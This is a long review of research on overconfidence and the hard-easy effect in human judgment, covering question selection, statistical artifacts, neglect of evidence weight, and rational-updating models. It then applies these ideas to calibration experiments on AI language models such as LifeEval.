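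Across all the data sets, mean confidence was the same for representative and selected questions, as the theory predicts, and the difference in overconfidence came from differences in accuracy. Ignoring the sign, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points in the representative sets and 10 in the selected ones, so the score of +1 is not the result of large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

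The matched sets address part of Griffin and Tversky's objection. At the same accuracy, selected questions produced twice as much overconfidence as random ones, so difficulty can't explain the whole difference. But the representative sets still had an overconfidence score of +5 (95% confidence interval 3 to 7), so random selection did not remove all overconfidence.

The error model that the same team used for scale-end effects predicts about 2 points of overconfidence at an accuracy of 65%, which would account for part of the remaining 5. Luck probably explains some of the rest. The 12 sets were among the lowest-scoring of the 35, so some may have had low accuracy because the random draw happened to include many surprising questions. Juslin and colleagues think this kind of error had little influence on the comparison, since each data point summarizes a whole study. If they are right, the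 rest of the gap may come from people who really did adjust too little. If luck played a part, it made the representative sets look worse, and the true effect of selection is larger than the 5 points between the two matched groups.

The hard-easy effect appeared even with representative sets of randomly chosen questions, but selecting the questions made it stronger. Before the corrections for statistical artifacts, responsiveness was about .28 for the selected sets and .47 for the representative ones.

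Nobody assigned studies to one method or the other, and they also differed in topic, laboratory and participants, which weakens the comparison. Many of the representative sets came from Sweden and many of the selected ones from the United States, though the researchers found the same difference within the Swedish studies and within the others. The loose definition of "selected" could instead have made the measured difference too small, because it covers any study that did not describe its method in detail, and some of those may have used questions that were as good as random.

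### A perfect judge on a trick test

Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, describes how a tester could make a perfectly calibrated judge look badly overconfident. The tester takes a set of claims on which the judge is calibrated, removes the true ones, and asks the judge about the rest.

For example, a judge might be 80% confident in each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true. If the test writer secretly removes 40 of the true claims, only 40 of the remaining 60 are true, and the judge looks overconfident by 13 points. If the writer removes all 80, every remaining claim is false and the judge looks overconfident by 80 points. The judge's opinions are the same throughout. Dorst's 2023 article, the published version of this draft, leaves out the recipe and uses the split between right and wrong answers instead, but keeps the simulation that went with it.

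In the simulation, an imaginary woman named Bianca can tell from a coin's markings exactly how likely it is to land heads. The chances range from 50% to 100%. In each test, she predicts heads for every coin in a set and states each coin's true chance of heads as her confidence. Dorst ran 100,000 such tests and grouped them by how many predictions were right.

| Accuracy on the test | Bianca's mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
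|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.7% | +12.7 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 77% | −13 |

A test can come out at 60% because it contains many coins with a weak bias, or because the coins landed badly. Bianca notices the weak coins and lowers her confidence a little, but she can't foresee bad luck. Her responsiveness between the hardest and easiest of these tests is only about .14, close to what Merkle's calculation gives for a perfect judge.

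The coins in this simulation are random, so nobody is picking trick questions, and the hard-easy effect comes from grouping the tests by their results. On its own, the simulation therefore supports the argument about luck more than the argument about question choice. It also produces very few hard tests. In the 2020 draft, only about 0.06% of the simulated tests had an accuracy as low as 60%, which is common in real tests.

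Dorst therefore added a model in which the test writer selects coins to reach a target difficulty. The writer draws a coin at random, predicts Bianca's guess, and keeps the coin only if it moves the test toward that difficulty. This rule easily produces tests with an accuracy of 60%, and Bianca is overconfident on them although she still reads every coin correctly. Dorst had written a small trivia quiz in much the same way, by thinking of questions and discarding those he guessed correctly. People who took it averaged 64% confidence and got 44% right.

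These models show that people with perfect judgment can still combine a low score with high confidence if the question writer screened the questions. They don't show that real people's judgment is good, because people with a real bias would also look overconfident on a test of trick questions. To distinguish bias from the effect of screening, a researcher needs questions that nobody screened.

### Random questions that still produce overconfidence

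Griffin and Tversky used such questions in their 1992 study, which they wrote to support a rival theory of how people weigh evidence. They drew pairs of US states at random, such as Alabama and Colorado, and asked which state had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. On population, people averaged 75% confidence and 68% accuracy. People were significantly overconfident about all three subjects, and more so about the two harder ones.

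Brenner and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at a summary by Juslin's own group of about 25 data sets with randomly chosen questions. Average confidence across all the studies was well calibrated. But people were overconfident in all five data sets with accuracy of 65% or less, by an average of 7 percentage points, and underconfident in all four with accuracy above 78%, by an average of 5. The theory had predicted good calibration on any random sample, easy or hard, so Brenner and colleagues concluded that it was wrong. The gaps of 7 and 5 points are probably overstated, because data sets selected for very high or low accuracy are likely to be extreme partly by chance.

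Juslin and colleagues reply that all three of Griffin and Tversky's tests were hard, with accuracy of 68% for population, 51% for voting rates and 49% for education. Below an accuracy of about 75%, several statistical effects produce apparent overconfidence, so finding greater overconfidence on hard tests proves little. By the same logic, a researcher could appear to show an underconfidence bias by using only very easy tests. Juslin and colleagues looked for a study that used representative questions, had an accuracy above 75% and still found significant overconfidence, but they did not find one.

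This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people are overconfident in general. It is a weaker defense of the theory that question choice causes the effect, because that theory predicts that people will be calibrated on hard random questions too. If they have no useful clue about which state has the higher voting rate, they should report about 50% confidence. Random errors in reporting also seem too small to explain the result for population. The team's error model predicts about 2 points of overconfidence at an accuracy of 68%, but Griffin and Tversky found 7.

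Dorst also tried random questions for his 2023 article and found even more overconfidence. He asked 200 Americans to compare the populations of random pairs of the 20 largest US cities. Their confidence averaged 79.8% and their accuracy was 68.0%. On questions that fewer than 75% of them answered correctly, confidence averaged 75.1% and accuracy 45.2%. On the easier questions, confidence averaged 84.7% and accuracy 92.1%.

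An accuracy of 45.2% is worse than guessing, so people must have shared some belief that led them to the wrong city. Dorst's original simulation almost never produced such low scores. Even with random errors added to Bianca's confidence, only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had an accuracy of 51.5% or lower. He got a much better fit by assuming that a person's evidence about a whole subject can be misleading, so their errors on different questions are correlated. But he thought of applying this model to the experiment only after seeing the results, and he advises taking the fit "with several grains of salt".

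### Which questions count as natural?

Dorst's cities also illustrate a deeper problem with the theory, which is that he drew the pairs at random but first had to choose a list to draw them from. Two of the country's 20 largest cities are often close in size, and Dorst asked about the city proper, excluding suburbs. San Jose has more people than Seattle within its city limits, though Seattle is the center of a larger urban area. Fame and the size of the surrounding region might be good clues for random pairs from the 300 largest cities but poor ones for pairs from the top 20. People might therefore be calibrated on one list and overconfident on the other, even though both samples would be random.

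Kahneman and Tversky object that it is far from clear what a representative set of questions about geography, politics or baseball would be, or how anyone could construct one. Juslin and colleagues' definition lets other researchers repeat a study, but it does not show that the questions came from the right set. Under the theory, the right set is the one from which people learned their clues, and nobody has a record of it. A defender of the theory could explain away almost any overconfidence on randomly chosen questions by saying that they came from the wrong set.

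Researchers can avoid the problem by studying predictions that people make anyway, since no researcher picks the questions. Brenner and colleagues list several studies of this kind that found overconfidence, including in physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia, economists' forecasts of recessions and amateur bridge players' predictions about their contracts. Physicians learn from the same sort of patients they later diagnose, so under the theory they should be well calibrated. These examples count against the claim that overconfidence comes only from the choice of questions. They are less informative about the hard-easy effect, because testing for it requires comparing easy and hard cases.

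A weaker version of the theory still holds despite these objections. The questions test writers choose make people look more overconfident than random questions would. The difference averages about 8 points in the Swedish team's review, and about 5 when the questions are equally difficult. But people still show some overconfidence on hard sets of random questions, and the known statistical effects are too small to explain all of it.

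### When selection matters to a user

Psychologists may never agree on the natural set of questions about geography, but someone who uses an AI model can easily identify the natural set for their own use. If a manager uses a model to process insurance claims, the natural set is the claims that reach the model.

If those claims are an ordinary mixture, a test made of selected questions will exaggerate the model's overconfidence. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case, because it consists of questions that AI models had failed. Suppose that when a model says it is 90% confident, it is right 70% of the time on a selected test and 90% of the time in ordinary use. Recalibrating it on the test would lower its stated confidence from 90% to 70%, and the manager's staff would spend their time checking claims that did not need it.

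The opposite can happen if the model's claims are selected but its test questions are not. The company might settle simple claims automatically, so that the model receives only those that did not fit the usual rules. Some customers also file false claims and make them look honest. In both cases, clues that work for claims in general will fail more often on the claims the model receives, and its confidence may not fall to match. A test on a random sample of all claims would then make the model look safer than it is. The manager would have to sample from the claims that reach the model to find out how often its 90% answers are right.

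## The case that judges adjust too little for difficulty

Luck in scoring, errors in reporting and the choice of questions don't fully explain the hard-easy effect. Some psychologists argue that the rest arises because, when a task gets harder, people either don't notice how much harder it is or don't lower their confidence to match.

### Strength and weight

Griffin and Tversky, who ran the study with random pairs of US states, think people pay too much attention to how strongly evidence points one way (its strength) and too little to how reliable it is (its weight). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. They predict that people will be overconfident in such cases and underconfident when the evidence is reliable but points only slightly one way.

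*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes how the two researchers tested this on 16 Stanford students. The students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that the coin favored heads. The most accurate student would win $20.

The correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails came up. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three spins therefore give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails also give 77%.

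| Heads | Spins | Share of heads | Justified confidence | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 17 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 19 | 33 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen justify the same confidence, but the students were overconfident by 8 points after the first sample and underconfident by 17.5 points after the second. In the last three rows, the share of heads and the students' confidence hardly change, while the justified confidence rises from 60% to 88%. Across all twelve samples in the experiment, strength had nearly six times as much influence on confidence as weight, when the two should have counted equally.

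This result is hard to explain as an artifact. The justified figures come from probability theory, so luck in scoring can't affect them. Errors at the ends of the scale can't explain the gaps either, because the table shows medians. If random errors are as likely to raise a report as to lower it, they leave the median unchanged, even when reports must stay between 50% and 100%. The sample was small, at sixteen students, but the largest gap was 28 points.

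Another coin experiment shows how the same habit can produce a hard-easy effect. Fifty students saw the results of 12 spins and judged which of two types of coin had produced them. In the easy version, one type landed heads 60% of the time and the other 25%. In the hard version, the figures were 60% and 50%. Seven heads justify 95% confidence in the 60% coin in the easy version but only 54% in the hard one. The students' median answers were 65% in the easy version and 55% in the hard one.

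Averaged over the four samples the students saw, justified confidence was about 31 points higher in the easy version, but their median confidence was only 6 points higher. Dividing 6 by 31 gives a responsiveness of about .19, with justified confidence used in place of accuracy. The students knew how often each coin landed heads, so they had all the information they needed to work out the justified confidence. Tversky thinks they considered how well the results fitted the 60% coin and neglected how badly the results fitted the other coin.

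People can also neglect what they knew before seeing the evidence. Another group learned that a coin had a 10% chance of favoring heads, then saw seven heads in ten spins. They should have been 36% confident that it favored heads, but their median answer was 60%.

### From coins to people

The theory is harder to test outside the laboratory, where the strength and weight of the evidence usually haven't been measured. So Tversky and Griffin compared people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about someone else. People know a great deal about themselves but often have only a strong impression of a stranger.

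Students who did not know each other talked for five minutes, then played a game in which each could cooperate with the other or try to take advantage. Beforehand, they predicted their own choices in some rounds and their partner's in others. They were 84% confident and 81% accurate about their own choices, but 83% confident and 68% accurate about their partner's. Confidence fell by one point while accuracy fell by 13, so responsiveness was only about .08.

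The comparison avoids two of the problems with earlier studies, because the researchers did not sort the predictions by their results and the students always knew whether they were predicting themselves or a near stranger. But the researchers could not measure the weight of the students' evidence, so the study doesn't prove that neglecting it caused the gap. The students may instead have had no idea how much harder it is to predict other people.

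Predictions about oneself can also be underconfident. Tversky and his colleagues asked 24 acquaintances who each had two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, these people were 66% confident in the option they thought more likely, and 23 of the 24 took it. If the arguments favor one job by two to one, a person may say they are about two-thirds confident, even though a small but stable advantage will lead to the same choice almost every time. Tversky acknowledges that people might instead give low estimates because they like to feel free when facing a decision and don't want to sound too sure.

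The students in the personality study by Brenner and colleagues, who were overconfident by 12.5 points, apparently predicted whatever answer best fitted each personality profile. The researchers asked a separate group to rate which answers seemed most typical of each of the two profiles. These ratings correlated with the students' predictions at .96 for one profile and .89 for the other.

But the profiles were weak evidence. Other students, who saw no profile, guessed how their classmates in general would answer. Their guesses had correlations of .61 and .75 with the real answers, compared with .48 and .55 for the predictions based on profiles. The students who saw profiles could therefore have done better by ignoring them and relying on what they knew about students in general. A repeat of the study in Tel Aviv found even more overconfidence, with 76.9% confidence and 56.7% accuracy, even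 though the five most accurate participants each won $20.

This fits the idea that people rely on vivid but unreliable evidence. It is weaker evidence about the hard-easy effect, because the researchers did not compare an easy version of the task with a hard one. In his final report on the project, *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1992) writes that the theory can explain why overconfidence depends on difficulty. The coin experiments support that claim more directly than the personality study does.

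### Confidence levels that stay fixed

Ferrell and McGoey proposed a different explanation in 1980, based on signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. They assume that a judge feels some degree of certainty about each answer, divides that feeling into levels, and assigns each level a figure, such as 70% or 95%. When the task gets harder, answers that feel equally certain are wrong more often, so the judge should require a stronger feeling before stating a high figure. Ferrell and McGoey think people don't raise these cutoffs enough. Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell applied this explanation to the hard-easy effect in 1996.

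Suppose a judge's inner evidence for the right answer varies from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge picks the right answer when the evidence is above zero and the wrong one when it is below, and feels more certain the further the evidence is from zero in either direction. On a medium task, the curve has an average of 1, and the judge is right 84% of the time.

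The judge states 96% confidence when the distance is more than 1 and 72% when it is less. Both confidence levels are perfectly calibrated on the medium task. The 1.0 cutoff and the confidence levels stay the same on an easy task, where the average of the curve is 1.5, and on a hard one, where it is 0.5.

| Task | Share of answers above the cut | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
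|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 93% | 88% | −5 |
| Medium | 52% | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Hard | 38% | 69% | 81% | +11 |

Confidence falls a little on the hard task because fewer answers feel certain enough to pass the cut. But only 82% of the answers above the cut are now right, and the judge still states 96% confidence in them. Responsiveness between the easy and hard tasks is about .32, close to the .37 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in their untrained group.

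Critics object that this only restates the hard-easy effect in signal detection terms. To explain the effect, the account must also specify what would make people move their cuts. For example, if people respond to cues about difficulty, a researcher can provide such a cue and see whether their confidence changes.

Baranski and Petrusic raise another problem. In its original form, the model implies that people take equally long to answer at every level of confidence. But their participants answered faster the more confident they were, at least when they tried to be accurate. They also took longer over harder comparisons even when they stated the same confidence. Their response times therefore held some information about difficulty that was missing from their stated confidence.

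### When a rational judge adjusts too little

A judge can adjust too little for difficulty without making any error in reasoning. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes a person who has just finished a quiz but doesn't know her score. She knows what score she expected beforehand, and she has an impression of how the quiz went. Her impression is right on average but contains random error, so her best estimate lies between the score she expected and the score her impression suggests.

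Suppose a quiz-taker expected to get 5 out of 10, got 2, and thinks she got 2. If her expectation and her impression are equally reliable, she should estimate 3.5, which is 1.5 points too high. If she expected 5 on an easy quiz, got 9, and thinks she got 9, she should estimate 7, which is 2 points too low. Her estimates differ by 3.5 points and her scores by 7, so her responsiveness is .5.

Her estimate is more accurate when her impression is clearer. If the impression's typical error is half as large as her expectation's, she should give the impression four times as much weight as her expectation, which lowers her estimate on the hard quiz to 2.6.

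An estimate of 3.5 is rational because she sometimes scores higher than 2 when her impression is that she got 2. If her expectations are sound, her scores on all the quizzes that leave her with this impression average 3.5. She overestimates her score on this quiz because it was unusually hard, which she couldn't have known for sure. Like the forecaster in Erev, Wallsten and Budescu's model, she can be right on average for each impression and still be wrong on average for hard quizzes.

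Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. Before each quiz, without knowing its difficulty, the students expected to get 5.36 questions right on average. They estimated their scores again after each quiz.

| Quiz | Mean score | Mean estimate after the quiz | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
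| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

The errors go in the direction the model predicts, but they are small. Responsiveness was about .88, far higher than in most studies of confidence in single answers. People who can't think of an answer to a trivia question usually know they got it wrong, so the students probably had clear impressions of their scores. Part of the error on hard quizzes may be a scale-end effect, since someone who got no questions right can't underestimate their score.

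The model also predicts that people with vaguer impressions will stay closer to their expectations. The students had rated how likely they thought each possible score was, which showed how unsure they were. The less sure students were of their own scores, the more they overestimated them on hard quizzes (r = .47) and underestimated them on easy ones (r = .45).

The students learned their scores after every quiz, but their errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. This also fits the model, because the students still didn't know how hard the next quiz would be. Vanity probably doesn't explain the errors, because on the same hard quizzes students underrated themselves by 1.36 points relative to another participant, even after the researchers adjusted for how both had done.

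Moore and Healy do not claim that people reason perfectly. Their model only requires estimates to fall between what people expected and what they experienced. It also doesn't explain why students were too sure of their estimates, since uncertainty about difficulty can't account for that error. When students assigned about 90% probability to a range of scores, the true score was in that range only 73% of the time.

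### Judgments about what people see

Visual tests give researchers more control over difficulty than trivia questions do. In Baranski and Petrusic's second experiment, 20 undergraduates saw a vertical line on each side of a marker and judged which line was nearer or farther. The researchers set the difficulty in advance by choosing the ratio of the two distances. The table shows the results for the half of the students who were not told whether their answers were right.

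| Ratio of the distances | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 88.7% | 81.0% | −7.7 |
| 1.04 | 76.6% | 77.9% | +1.3 |
| 1.01 | 58.9% | 75.8% | +16.9 |

Accuracy fell by almost 30 points from the easiest comparisons to the hardest, but confidence fell by only about 5, a responsiveness of .17. Responsiveness was also .17 in the other half of the group, who were told after each judgment whether they had been right.

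Some of the hardest comparisons worked like trick questions. For one pair of distances, people were right only 25.5% of the time when the farther line was on the right, but their confidence was still 77.9%. People were also overconfident, by an average of 17 points, on the other pair at the hardest level, which did not mislead them in this way. Their accuracy on that pair was above 50% whichever side the farther line was on.

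A responsiveness of .17 still understates how well people adjusted for difficulty. The easy and hard comparisons came in random order without labels, so people had to judge difficulty from the same noisy impression they used to answer. Under the bell-curve model described above, a judge with the same accuracy who stated exactly the right confidence for each impression would average about 79% confidence on the easiest comparisons and 71% on the hardest. That is a responsiveness of only about .28, with overconfidence of about 12 points on the hardest comparisons. On this rough calculation, most of the hard-easy effect in the experiment would appear even with perfect judgment.

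The first experiment included an obvious difference in difficulty. Five people had to answer within 0.45 seconds, while five others could take their time. All ten found out after every judgment whether they had been right. The rushed group was right 77.0% of the time and the careful group 91.5%, but their mean confidence was 81.5% and 86.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five people per group could easily be too few to detect a real difference in confidence. Baranski and Petrusic note that earlier researchers had found the same thing and concluded that people fit the confidence scale to their working conditions. But when the same people switch between fast and careful answers within a session, they tend to be less confident in the fast ones.

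Some psychologists doubt that people are ever overconfident about what they perceive, except in the case of illusions. In a 1993 study that Moore and Healy describe, Björkman, Juslin and Winman asked people which of two weights was heavier and which of two rectangles was longer, and found a general tendency toward underconfidence. Their theory predicts underconfidence at every level of accuracy between guessing and certainty. Baranski and Petrusic contradicted this prediction when they found overconfidence in all three of their experiments.

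Differences in difficulty may explain much of this disagreement. The careful group in Baranski and Petrusic's first experiment was right about 80% of the time even on the hardest comparisons, and was not overconfident on any of them. A researcher who used only comparisons that easy would conclude that people underrate their eyesight. Harvey, who reviewed the dispute in 1997, thought no single theory could account for everything that influences confidence.

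### Telling people how hard the task is

The artifact view and the psychological view overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Brenner and colleagues call the hard-easy effect "as much a statistical as a psychological phenomenon". Random error in what people see or remember is psychological, but its effect on average confidence follows from statistics. Merkle's proof that nearly every judge shows a hard-easy effect therefore doesn't rule out a psychological cause.

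The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers set the difficulty in advance and tell people about it.

| Explanation | Difficulty set in advance but not revealed | Difficulty also revealed to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in scoring | No hard-easy effect | No hard-easy effect |
| Random errors at the ends of the scale | Small effect | Small effect |
| Uncertainty about difficulty | Effect | Little or no effect |
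| Cuts that stay fixed | Effect | Effect, unless people move their cuts |
| Neglect of weight | Effect | Effect |

If the woman in Moore and Healy's example learned that people like her usually get 2 out of 10 on this quiz, she would expect a 2 and no longer overestimate her score. A judge who neglects the weight of evidence would adjust their estimate much less on learning that the evidence is unreliable.

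A good experiment would therefore sort tasks into difficulty classes before anyone answers them and tell only some participants each task's class. If confidence follows accuracy much more closely among the participants who were told, uncertainty about difficulty was a large part of the cause. Juslin and colleagues estimate that random errors in reporting could lower responsiveness from 1 to about .78, so only a figure well below .78 in this group would be good evidence that people fail to use what they were told about difficulty.

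If the researchers told people that others got 60% of such questions right, people could repeat that figure. The researchers would learn more by describing what makes the task hard, such as the ratio of the two distances or the number of spins.

The coin experiments come close to this design, since the students knew everything that determined the right answer and still barely adjusted. But they needed a formula that few people know, so they may have failed only at the mathematics and might not make the same mistake on ordinary questions. The predictions about partners avoid this problem, though nobody told those students how much less accurate they would be.

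Warning people that a task is hard doesn't seem to be enough to correct their overconfidence. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments in which people were almost uniformly overconfident about a variety of judgments, even after such a warning. Any adjustment they made was too small. Experience of failure may work better. Arkes, Christensen, Lai and Blumer (1987) reduced people's overconfidence by giving them a few especially hard questions at the start of a test and showing them their results.

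None of these studies compares people who know the difficulty of each task with people who don't, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from uncertainty about difficulty. The comparison requires only tasks of known difficulty and a record of stated confidence, so researchers can use the same approach with AI models without a theory of what happens inside them. Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test provides tasks whose difficulty varies in a known way.

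## Experiments that vary task difficulty for AI models

Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models on six sets of questions, with most of their analyses preregistered. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 points on average. The table shows the average of the eleven models on each set.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
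|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Judge whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval | Predict a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR | Solve logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| BoolQ | Answer true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SAT-EN | Answer questions about a passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |

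(Rounding accounts for the one-point discrepancy in the LifeEval row.)

A simple average of the six rows gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so the overall figures depend on how much weight each set gets. The models were overconfident on the four harder sets and underconfident on the two easiest, which looks like a hard-easy effect. But the sets also differ in subject and format, and the researchers inferred each set's difficulty from the results. The pattern is uneven too, since the models were more overconfident on BoolQ than on LifeEval even though they were much more accurate on BoolQ.

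For HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told the models that the answers were their own. The 52% is therefore the share of supplied answers that were true, not a measure of the models' accuracy. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54% in these answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 96%.

The same logic puzzles were hard for some models and easy for others. Four models averaged 96% accuracy and 94% confidence on the 86 puzzles, while the other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. Confidence differed by 16 points between the two groups and accuracy by 59, so responsiveness was only about .27. A user who knew how hard people find these puzzles could not have predicted which models would fail.

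### Predicting an age at death

The team designed LifeEval so that they would know each question's difficulty before any model answered it. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death, then states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, when asked about an American man who has lived to at least 25, a model might predict that he will die at 78 and state 35% confidence that this is within five years of the truth.

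The researchers calculate the true probability from life tables, in which the US Social Security Administration lists the chance of dying at each age. If a model predicts age k and the allowed error, or radius, is r years, the probability of success is

p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. Suppose a man of 25 has a 60% chance of living to 77, and men of 77 have a 5% chance of dying before their next birthday. His chance of dying at 77 is then 3%. If the chances for 78 and 79 are also about 3%, a prediction of 78 has about a 9% chance of being within one year.

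The same tables show which prediction has the highest probability of success, and the researchers define difficulty as 1 minus that probability. A perfect forecaster would average a 56.8% probability of success over the whole test. The models' predictions averaged between 48.4% and 54.5%, so most models predicted lifespans well, and their main errors were in their confidence.

| Radius | Stated confidence | True probability | Overconfidence score |
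|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The models' confidence fell by 46 points from the easiest setting to the hardest, while the true probability fell by 82, a responsiveness of .56. The models were less confident on harder tasks but more overconfident, because their confidence fell less than the true probability did.

We can learn little about the models from the overall LifeEval score of +7, because it depends on the four radii the researchers chose. If they had used only the 20-year radius, the models would have looked underconfident. The change in confidence between radii is more informative.

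### How much the models differ

For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply its overconfidence rises with difficulty. Subtracting that slope from 1 gives the model's approximate responsiveness, because most models' true probability of success stayed close to the highest achievable probability.

| Model | Type | Slope | Approximate responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | .053 | .95 |
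| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | .092 | .91 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | .180 | .82 |
| o3 | Reasoning | .189 | .81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | .327 | .67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | .192 | .81 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | .604 | .40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | .782 | .22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | .874 | .13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | .941 | .06 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | .996 | .00 |

The average slope is .168 for the reasoning models and .732 for the chat models, so their responsiveness is about .83 and .27, respectively. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averages .94 for the reasoning models and .48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence, and its overconfidence rose almost one point for every point of difficulty, so its confidence hardly varied with the radius given in the questions.

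Michael and colleagues compare the reasoning models' better results to the finding that people become less overconfident when they think about why they might be wrong. But "reasoning" here is a marketing label that doesn't reliably show how much a model reasoned during the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team classes as a chat model, solved 96.5% of the logic puzzles, while the two Claude Sonnet models classed as reasoning models solved only 42% and 45%. The Sonnet models still adjusted well on LifeEval. Long reasoning may help, but comparing these models can't separate its effect from that of other differences, such as size, age and training.

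### Can an artifact explain the LifeEval result?

LifeEval scores each prediction by its calculated probability of success rather than by when one particular person dies, so luck in scoring can't produce the hard-easy effect there. The test also covers a fixed grid of ages, sexes and radii. Nobody picked surprising cases, so the choice of questions can't explain the effect either.

Errors at the ends of the scale could still contribute, since the true probabilities are near 0% at the smallest radius and near 100% at the largest. Juslin and colleagues estimated that people's reports contain random errors with a standard deviation of 14 points. Errors of that size in the models' reports would raise an average of 9.6% to about 12% and lower an average of 92% to about 90%, leaving responsiveness at about .95. To raise the average from 9.6% to 34.2%, the errors would need a standard deviation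 of about 95 points on a 100-point scale.

The models' habit of rounding to the nearest 5% matters even less, since it changes a figure by at most 2.5 points.

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise, arguing that confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy. But random reporting errors don't explain their LifeEval result. At any given radius, such errors raise some reports and lower others, so they cancel out in the average except at the ends of the scale. A flat slope requires errors that consistently raise confidence on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

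Uncertainty about difficulty could cause this. A model that doesn't know how widely ages at death vary might stay close to its usual level of confidence, like Moore and Healy's quiz-taker, who relied partly on the score she had expected. That could explain a moderate shortfall such as Claude Sonnet 4's. It is a poor explanation for Claude Haiku 3's, because the question states the radius, and even a rough idea of human lifespans shows that guessing within one year is much harder than within 20. Claude Haiku 3 had information about difficulty but barely used it, like the students in Tversky and Griffin's coin experiments.

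Some models may have memorized the answers, since the life tables are public and developers could have included them in the training data. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in every response and judge whether the response used specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of responses from each of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of o3's. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the two most responsive models, so part of their success may come from memorization.

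A model that remembers the tables is right to use them, but its good calibration on LifeEval is then weak evidence of how it would handle a difficult insurance claim. But memory doesn't explain all the good results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence of using the tables in only one of its 751 responses, and its responsiveness was still .82. When the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of the tables, the chat models' average slope was .728, almost the same as before. The reasoning models' average was .197, but the slopes for three of the five were each based on 45 responses or fewer.

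LifeEval is therefore good evidence that the hard-easy effect in some AI models is more than a statistical artifact. But it is a single, unusual task, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Those models ranged from barely adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the task to adjusting it almost fully, so users have little basis for guessing how a new model will behave without testing it.

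### Asking for confidence before the answer

A model's responsiveness also depends on how the researcher asks for its confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, using physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. In their own method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, before answering them in response to a separate prompt.

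This reduced the models' calibration error, mainly on hard questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 48.5 points when it gave its answer and confidence together, and 16.1 points when it estimated its score without answering. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, the error fell from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o, from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 27 to 14.5 for Llama 3. (The published table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the 58.4% reduction that the paper reports for GPT-4o is really Claude's.)

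The method could worsen calibration on easy questions. Llama 3 got 90% of the college biology questions right under both methods, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 points to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

For Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet, confidence mostly fell overall and stayed fairly flat across levels of accuracy. A general reduction like this improves calibration on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones, but doesn't change how much confidence varies with difficulty. Only GPT-4o's confidence clearly became more sensitive to difficulty.

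A smaller test shows how large the change in GPT-4o could be. The researchers gave it 100 written-answer questions from each of two sets.

| Method | Accuracy on easier set | Confidence on easier set | Accuracy on harder set | Confidence on harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 74% | 77% | 31% | 87% |
| Ten answers, then an estimated score | 74% | 78% | 36% | 78% |
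| Estimated score without answering | 74% | 75% | 36% | 25% |

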